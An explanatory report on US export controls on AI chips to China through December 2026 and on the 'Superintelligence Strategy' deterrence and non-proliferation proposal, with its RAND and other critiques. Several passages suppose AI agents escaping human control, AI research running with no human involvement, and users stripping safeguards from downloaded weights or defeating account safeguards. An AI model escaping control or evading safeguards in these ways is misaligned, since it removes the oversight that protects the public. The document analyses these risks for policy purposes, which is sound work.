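# Non-proliferation and chip export controls in the AI competition between the United States and China

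## Chips, model weights and the rules on their export

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, and developers in both countries depend on specialised processors that only a handful of companies can make. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make them. These restrictions are export controls, laws that require sellers to get government permission, called a licence, before supplying listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Advocates of tighter controls want to preserve an American lead, keep computing power from the Chinese military, or gain time to make AI safe. Critics expect the controls to deprive American companies of a large market and speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

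Many people in the same debate call for non-proliferation, which means preventing more actors from acquiring a dangerous capability. In AI, this often means withholding a model's weights, a file of the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips at a port, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

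### What an AI chip does

Nearly all the computation in an AI model is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. A general-purpose processor, like the main one in a laptop, runs varied instructions in quick succession, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for games, but the same parallel structure also suits AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, adapted its GPUs to AI. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores. Each first-generation core multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in each tick of the chip's clock.

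A chip also has to fetch the numbers it multiplies, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Since 2016 Nvidia has fitted its data-centre chips with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, connected to it by a very wide link. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. Memory now limits the speed of many AI tasks, and US regulators now control it as well as the processor.

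Training a model takes many chips because it requires an enormous amount of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight in the model for each word or word fragment in the training data. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, a figure US regulators once used to identify the most advanced models. Nvidia's H200, a chip prominent in the American debate, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that peak. A single H200 would need roughly 8,000 years. A hundred thousand of them, wired together to exchange results constantly, would need about a month.

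Running a finished model takes less arithmetic per word than training it, but the developer has to repeat that arithmetic for every user. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so one working copy needs at least eight chips, and a popular service needs many copies. Developers therefore have to divide their compute, the processing power for training and running models, between the two uses. A laboratory short of chips can train a better model or serve more customers with its current one, but it may struggle to do both.

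### From American design to Taiwanese manufacture

No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, its American rival AMD, and companies such as Google design them, using software mainly from American suppliers. The designers have no factories that can make the chips, so they send the finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

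TSMC builds each chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For every layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc, and other machines then etch the pattern, deposit material and inspect the result. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. American firms and Japan's Tokyo Electron supply much of the remaining chipmaking equipment. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and the American firm Micron also supplies it. TSMC or a specialist contractor then packages memory and processor together, and server makers assemble the packages into racks.

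This arrangement gives Washington its leverage but also makes that leverage depend on allies. Chinese companies, including Huawei, can design capable AI chips. Manufacturing them in quantity is harder because Chinese foundries have no access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and high-bandwidth memory is a second bottleneck. Controls on finished chips affect Chinese developers immediately, while controls on equipment more gradually limit China's ability to replace the chips it cannot buy. The equipment controls work only as long as the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate or American law can reach their companies.

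### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls. Its regulations classify goods by technical characteristics, and for AI chips the main one is a score called total processing performance, or TPP. To compute it, one takes the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on:

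TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation)

An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Under the rules of October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. So do some chips with lower scores that pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, because a buyer could otherwise get round the threshold by linking many small chips.

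Whether a seller can get an export licence depends on the review policy BIS applies to the product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and weigh the buyer, the intended use and any conditions the applicant accepts. A government can keep the licence requirement but loosen the control a great deal by moving a product from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

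Controls can also apply to specific buyers. Exporters need a licence to send specified goods to companies and institutions on the Entity List, often including goods that would otherwise need none. BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the list in October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since then, foreign foundries have needed a US licence to send them chips.

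A Taiwanese factory needs American permission to fill a Chinese order because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US jurisdiction to an item made abroad if its maker used specified American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Every advanced foundry uses some of these, so a chip can come under US law even if it never enters the United States. A separate provision covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.

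### From the 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued controls on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. The rules initially required a licence only for chips that reached thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the processing power but exchanged data more slowly.

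A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The rule, which took effect in November 2023, dropped the test of exchange speed and introduced the TPP score and a companion measure of performance per area. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever they take delivery. Nvidia again designed a chip to stay under the limits, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 is slow at arithmetic for its generation but has fast memory, so it is considerably better at running models than at training them.

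More rules followed at shorter intervals. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a way for vetted foreign data centres to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. That December, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and began controlling high-bandwidth memory as a separate product.

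In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world. The rule gave eighteen close allies and partners broad exemptions and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Arms-embargoed countries such as China remained shut out.

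The Diffusion Rule also contained the first US export control on model weights themselves. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight ones, since a licence requirement has little purpose once anyone can download the weights. A company that wanted to store the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) on a server abroad would have had to seek a licence or meet security conditions.

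Companies were to begin complying with the AI Diffusion rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which later caused trouble.

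### H200 sales and the May 2026 guidance

US policy on chip exports to China changed several times in 2025. According to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, a commentary from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours wider sales, the administration banned the sale of Nvidia's H20 to China in April and reversed itself in July. It started issuing licences in August, after Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. A later section covers the arguments for that decision.

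On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips still need a licence. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits, but its next generation of chips, Blackwell, does not. Approval depends on several conditions. Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of the same product shipped to American customers. Production for China may not take foundry capacity away from chips meant for the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.

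Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between the best controlled chip and the best chip available to Chinese buyers from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. Those figures are consistent with a move from the H20 to the H200, which scores almost seven times as high. These factors compare individual chips. The compute gap, which is the ratio of American developers' total computing power to that of Chinese developers, also depends on how many chips each side obtains, so a licence policy under which few sales go through would hardly change it.

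The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent from one section of the regulations to another. Because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked the agency whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered on 31 May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that a licence was necessary even when the company receiving the chips was outside China. Data centres that already had such chips could continue using them for the time being, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

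### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The guidance still left a large gap. A Chinese company needed a licence to have advanced chips delivered to its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian company and use them over the internet. US export law had deliberately left this practice, known as remote access, unregulated. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

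The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening. An interim final rule takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" in these documents simply means AI; an executive order changed the official term.)

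The central provision controls end use. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster for frontier training but large enough for a good deal of research or a commercial service. Several sites count as one if their operator has linked them to work as a unit, so the operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across neighbouring buildings.

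The duty also continues after the sale. A data centre that buys chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Operators that were already providing such a service have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat.

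How much the rule restricts will depend on what sellers can find out. Whether it applies depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster, whose clients have to comply, calls several of the agency's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 lend that objection some support.

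The rule makes three further changes:

- Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to a buyer or place for which the seller had no licence. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files reports.
- Foundries face a tighter version of a rule from January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that rule BIS presumes that a chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise, for example because the US government has approved the designer or because a trusted packaging firm certifies that the chip has too few transistors. The new rule removes some of these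 ways out for designers with a location or parent company in a restricted country. A Chinese firm will find it harder to have AI chips made abroad under an innocuous description.
- The Diffusion Rule has formally gone, and with it the export classification for model weights. BIS had never enforced it.

The regulations of December 2026 cover more than those of 2023 but are more permissive for one class of chip. Exporting an H200 to Shanghai requires a licence, which officials no longer presume they will refuse. A data centre in São Paulo also needs a licence for the same chip.

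### What Congress was considering in early December 2026

All of these are agency rules, which a president can get rewritten within weeks, as happened in 2025. Members of both parties have tried to write some of them into law by attaching bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three such measures in July. The effort gained support in the autumn. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus in favour of limits was growing, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott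 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest outline of the terms, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the details may differ.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
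| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department write rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips after export, either by locating them or by checking inventories |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allied governments to align their own rules |

On this account, the H200 would remain available case by case, but Congress would have a new power to object. This may have little practical effect for now, since Faisal also reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The MATCH Act would reach furthest into the supply chain, though negotiators had already softened it. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised version would require American permission. As of 5 December, none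 of the three bills was law.

### Two aims under one name

"Non-proliferation" comes from nuclear policy. The treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons, including China, and commits its other members to do without them. People who apply the idea to AI disagree, often without remarking on it, about how China should be treated. Some want to keep dangerous capabilities from China, while others regard it as a fellow great power with the same interest in keeping them from terrorists, criminals and rogue states.

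These aims require different policies. A terrorist group planning a biological attack needs a capable model that someone else has trained, either through an account whose safeguards it can defeat or through weights it can download or steal. The relevant protections are laboratory security, user screening, and restraint in publishing weights. Chinese laboratories can train their own models, so holding them back requires limiting their compute. Chip controls are designed to do this, but they do little against terrorists, who don't need large numbers of chips. Rogue states such as North Korea are an intermediate case. They are already under embargo and are more likely to steal or download a frontier model than to train one.

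Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts part of this difference into mathematical form. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. Suppose that an actor finds a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, whether by theft, by its own development or by using a rival's release. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model would add an amount *q* to the actor's capability, then publishing the weights today raises the actor's expected capability at time *t* by

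ΔC = q · e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative values, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. After one year, they have therefore gained only about 39 per cent of *q* from publication and would have had the rest anyway. Opportunistic attackers with few resources have a rate near zero and gain almost all of it. Defenders with modest means, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, have a rate of 0.70 and gain about half.

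On these assumptions, withholding weights hinders amateurs much more than states, and it delays some of the people who would use the AI model for protection. Commey compares four release policies, from strict control to nearly unrestricted publication, and finds that each comes out best under some plausible-looking values, so the formula does not show that publication is the better choice. Much depends on how heavily one counts the harm from a file that nobody can withdraw. The formula also treats access to a capability as all or nothing, which limits its use in the dispute over China, because rival states care about who is ahead and by how much.

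Strategists address that concern with the concept of strategic stability, a condition in which neither rival gains by striking first or by racing to build up its arms. The standard example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their defences against each other's missiles very small. A missile shield, though purely defensive, could have made war more likely. A country with a good shield might hope to destroy most of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down the few fired in return. The rival, foreseeing this, would build more missiles, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to fire them before it lost them. The treaty left both populations exposed to retaliation, which removed much of the reason to strike first and some of the reason to build more missiles.

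## The proposal to deny advanced AI to rogue actors and keep a balance between great powers

During the Cold War, the nuclear powers relied on deterrence against one another and tried to keep bomb material away from everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues for a similar approach to AI, in which fear of sabotage should restrain the great powers, while controls on chips, models and users should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. The rest of the strategy, which the paper calls competitiveness, covers military use of AI, domestic chip factories, easier immigration for AI scientists, and laws for AI systems that act on their own.

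Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests in AI and defence companies. Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold training data to AI laboratories and worked for the US Defense Department. Schmidt and Wang therefore had a financial interest in some of the paper's recommendations, such as faster military adoption of AI.

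*Superintelligence Strategy* presents its proposal as a middle course between two extremes. At one extreme, developers publish the weights of every model, so rogue states get them too. At the other, one country builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project and keeps a monopoly on it. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer a world in which several "responsible states" have powerful AI and rogue actors do not. Their historical models are the International Atomic Energy Agency and its counterpart for chemical weapons, which send inspectors to check what states are doing. They consider the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, an example of too much control.

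### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

Six months later, Hendrycks restated the case for deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre. They argued that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. These might include missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear retaliation, the danger that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty addressed. No promise of peaceful intent would reassure the rivals, who would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI.

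Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to disrupt such a project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to begin. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The paper seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. It argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

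Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAIM is only partly like nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first. They compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. They also say MAIM would not need to last as long as nuclear deterrence has, only for some years until states could verify limits on one another's AI projects. To make it less volatile, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to give one another some view of what happens in their data centres. The original paper also recommends placing data centres far from cities.

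MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and people can accept one without the other. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three steps and puts a personal estimate on each:

- China comes to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 per cent).
- Expecting this, China responds with sabotage that delays American development by at least six months (60 per cent).
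- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Someone who gave the forecast a much higher probability could still reject the recommendation, because the same sequence of events might end in nuclear war. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad that war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future in which China keeps its power.

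### RAND's objections and the authors' reply

RAND, an American research organisation that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, published a commentary within days of the paper's release. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) shared the paper's aim of keeping the competition stable but doubted that threats of sabotage would achieve it.

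Critics called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the state bidding for total dominance, and that its rivals are acting in self-defence. Their reply is persuasive only if others can recognise a bid for dominance. A government whose companies are building data centres for paying customers would regard an attack on those centres as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet view building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes.

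Rehman and colleagues also warned that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes with any race to superintelligence, and that clear communication and inspections would reduce it. They have a point, since spies and military planners will study rival data centres whatever strategists recommend. But a government that has publicly committed to sabotage may act on weaker evidence than it otherwise would, to protect its credibility.

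The RAND authors' third objection goes to the logic of deterrence. A state that halts its programme loses the programme, and so does a state that suffers successful sabotage. It might as well carry on and hope. Suppose that winning the race is worth *V* to a government, that sabotage would stop it with probability *p*, and that trying brings additional costs *k*. If halting is worth nothing, the government will race whenever

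(1 − p)V − k > 0

Even if sabotage works nine times out of ten, the additional costs must exceed a tenth of the prize's value, *V*, to deter anyone. This is hard to achieve for a prize as large as the proposal describes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, by changing two terms. The additional costs rise, because a state that insists on racing has to spend heavily on protecting its projects and faces further escalation. Halting also need not mean giving up everything, because if rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a government that avoids those methods keeps the rest of its AI industry. Racing is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)V − k is greater than *W*, the value of that industry. This is a better argument for deterrence, but it works only if rivals can tell permitted research from forbidden research and leave the permitted research alone.

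*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and that the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tried to take the grid down. They concede that a threshold as loose as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) would deter nobody. The analogy is weaker than they suggest, because an attacker who blacks out a country knows that the act is grave, while a laboratory may automate its research so gradually that no single step looks like a violation.

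Two of the RAND authors have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) accepts that an all-out race would be dangerous but calls for making American AI infrastructure resilient enough to withstand disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily protected, secretive race would cause panic.

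Cold War practice supports both sides. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers left their cities exposed, but they protected their missiles, for instance by putting them in submarines, so that neither had to fire early for fear of losing them. Leaving data centres vulnerable therefore adds to stability if they are more like cities, but invites attack if they are more like missiles.

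### Denying AI to terrorists and rogue states

Deterrence works on opponents who have something to lose and whom a government can find. Terrorists often meet neither condition, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting their capability instead of trying to influence their intentions. They propose the same for AI agents that escape human control. A rogue actor could train its own model, obtain someone else's weights, or misuse a model that a company offers as a service, and the proposal includes a barrier to each.

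**Compute security** means knowing where high-end AI chips are and who has them. A licence would create a record for each chip, which officials would update whenever the chip changed hands. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed or disabled obsolete chips, so that supposed scrap could not reach a black market. The proposal also includes larger penalties for violations and security features in the chips themselves, such as a way to check their location. Manufacturers could add some of these features through software updates.

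American export law works mainly by approving or refusing sales. The rule of November 2026 adds a continuing duty, but it concerns whom a data centre serves. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose something closer to the custody of dangerous materials, which lasts until the materials are destroyed.

**Information security** protects model weights. The proposal calls for laboratories to be able to keep out well-financed terrorist groups and stop their own employees from stealing weights, but describes security against a superpower as implausible. RAND researchers have devised a five-level scale for protecting weights. Hendrycks has recommended the third or fourth level and called the fifth, which would resist the most capable states, a daunting task. Many researchers in American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many would fail to get a security clearance. The time and money spent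 on secrecy would also slow the laboratories down.

Weaker security against China is also consistent with MAIM. Delaney argues that people who favour the strategy should advise against the fifth security level, because rivals who can see into a project have less reason to panic and can disrupt it by milder means. However, China may then obtain the weights of leading American models. Terrorists could steal them from whichever country guarded them less well, so American laboratories would depend on Chinese security without being able to set its standard.

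The proposal would ban developers from publishing the weights of models with the abilities of an expert virologist, which could guide a user through making a dangerous pathogen. Commey's formula suggests that such a ban would hinder amateurs most. However, the ban would have to cover every country with capable developers, because a single release anywhere would make such a model widely available, and Chinese laboratories have continued to publish weights since 2025.

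**AI security** covers models that companies offer as a service. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people used them, and check who their customers were. A virologist with a verified identity could get help that an anonymous user could not. The proposal compares this with how companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for the sequences of known pathogens. It also favours government testing of models, under what it calls light-touch legislation.

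Customer checks no longer help once a group has its own copy of the weights. The only remaining barrier is then the supply of chips, which works better the more chips the group needs. A trillion-weight model can run on eight H200s, which fit in a single server. A terrorist cell that wants advice on a pathogen needs only one copy of the model, and no realistic system of records would reliably stop it from getting one server. An attacker who wants to run a thousand copies against computer networks would need 8,000 chips, and a rogue state that wants to train a frontier model would need even more. Compute security is therefore weakest against bioterrorism, one of the main threats the proposal is meant to address, and more useful against large-scale cyberattacks and rogue states.

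### Why rivals might cooperate

Under the proposal, great powers are expected to track their chips out of self-interest. A terrorist group that acquired chips from a Chinese data centre might use them against China. Hendrycks compares this to nuclear material, where the United States and Russia both benefit when Russia knows where its own plutonium and uranium are. In most arms control, a state that limits its weapons while its rival does not ends up weaker, but a state that keeps better records of its chips gives up very little, even if its rival does nothing.

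The proposal cites as a precedent the programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress created it in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and leaving thousands of nuclear weapons in the hands of governments that could barely pay their guards. The United States helped its former enemy control this arsenal because someone else might otherwise have got hold of it. It paid to move warheads safely, build secure storage and dismantle missiles. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan to Tennessee.

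Russia in the 1990s needed money and could not afford to protect its weapons, whereas China today can pay for its own security. The United States is also trying to limit China's supply of advanced chips, while it was not trying to deprive Russia of nuclear material as such. An honest Chinese inventory of chips would reveal smuggled ones and, under MAIM, would help an adversary plan an attack on the data centres it listed. Russia ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States by the end of 2014, after relations between the two countries had broken down.

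The shared interest is also weaker when a leak would endanger one power more than the other. States have sometimes helped others acquire weapons that mainly threatened somebody else. By most accounts, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s, when both countries regarded India as an adversary. A great power might similarly tolerate chips reaching a friendly government that the other power considered a rogue state.

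A modest version of the proposal avoids some of these problems. Each country could keep its own register and guard its own data centres without showing the records to anyone. This would make theft harder without requiring trust. But neither side could check the other's work, and Hendrycks and Khoja want verification to develop eventually into enforceable agreements. They argue that deterrence would give states a reason to accept verification, since wary rivals would rather see into each other's projects than guess, but no government has yet tested this with AI.

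### How closely chips resemble enriched uranium

Much of the case for compute security rests on comparing AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. The comparison is strongest when it comes to scarcity. The Manhattan Project invested heavily in enriching uranium at Oak Ridge as well as designing the bomb at Los Alamos, because a design was useless without the material. Advanced AI likewise needs a great many chips as well as good ideas, and chips are hard to make. TSMC is so dominant that chip production is even more concentrated than uranium enrichment.

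Chips are in some ways easier to track than highly enriched uranium, which gives off only weak radiation that a smuggler can shield. Each chip can have a unique identifier, and a chip connected to a network can help prove where it is. Large data centres are also difficult to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. None of this helps much with finding a few servers in an ordinary building.

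The comparison between AI chips and uranium is weaker when it comes to quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. That figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. AI has no equivalent, because the number of chips needed for a given ability depends on the task and falls as developers find more efficient methods. A limit on chips that is low enough to prevent dangerous uses today may be too high in two years.

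Inspectors also have more trouble telling peaceful uses from dangerous ones with chips than with uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can infer a good deal about the material's purpose by measuring its enrichment. The same H200 chip can recommend films, search for new drugs or help to plan a cyberattack. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is in its registered location, but to find out what it is computing they would need access to the owner's software, which companies and governments guard closely.

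Chips also differ from the uranium in a bomb because they can be reused to train one model after another. In that respect, they are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Their most dangerous product is a model's weights, a file that anyone who has it can copy. Customers can also use chips remotely from another continent. Guarding the hardware is therefore not enough without also checking the users and protecting the weights, which the proposal addresses with its other two barriers.

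A single theft of uranium-235 creates a lasting danger because the material stays usable for longer than any government will exist, whereas chips wear out and better ones overtake them within a few years. This difference favours chip controls, because if a country tightens them after a period of smuggling and prevents new leaks, the stolen chips will lose much of their value.

The comparison between chips and uranium supports careful accounting for large collections of chips, while the other barriers provide much of the protection against small groups. The comparison offers less support for keeping chips from China. The people who run the nuclear system want China, a recognised nuclear power, to guard its fissile material, and they don't try to take it away. If chips are like uranium, the obvious role for China is to guard them too.

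### What the strategy implies for chip sales to China

Hendrycks and his co-authors are inconsistent about whether the barriers are aimed at China. They accept a world of several capable states and do not expect to keep American model weights from a superpower, which suggests that the barriers are meant for terrorists and rogue states. Yet they cite smuggling into China as an example of weak enforcement of chip controls. They also list export controls, along with domestic manufacturing, as a means of competitiveness. In that chapter they describe the West's advantage in chips as decisive and warn that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse it and let China "potentially become a unipolar force". One passage ends by introducing "a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the section that follows discusses immigration instead.

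Hendrycks addressed part of the ambiguity when the paper came out by distinguishing between keeping chips from terrorists and keeping them from powerful states. Hendrycks wrote that keeping them from powerful states was worth considering, but the paper concentrated on rogue states and groups outside any government's control. A supporter of the strategy can therefore favour or oppose chip sales to China, depending on which parts of it they emphasise.

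An export policy aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states would depend on whether a buyer could account for its chips. A Chinese company that registered its H200s, admitted inspectors and screened the people renting them might qualify, while a careless buyer in a friendly country might not. The conditions the US government attached to H200 sales in January 2026 partly follow this reasoning, since recipients have to screen their customers. The government's refusal to sell more powerful chips does not follow it, and neither does a rule based on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters.

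The United States has a competitive reason to refuse to sell chips to Chinese developers. If a country's economic and military strength will depend on how many chips it has, as the authors expect, each chip sold to a Chinese developer reduces the American advantage. Manufacturing capacity is also limited, so a chip sold to China may be one that an American company could have used.

Deterrence is harder to apply because a successful ban on chips could increase the pressure to attack that MAIM is meant to contain. Delaney notes that the danger to China comes from the size of the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China has little reason to fear losing its power or to resort to sabotage. Delaney adds that a shortage of compute might leave China uncompetitive even with stolen copies of the best American models. On the other hand, fewer chips would make it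 harder for China to bid for dominance itself, which the proposal is also meant to prevent.

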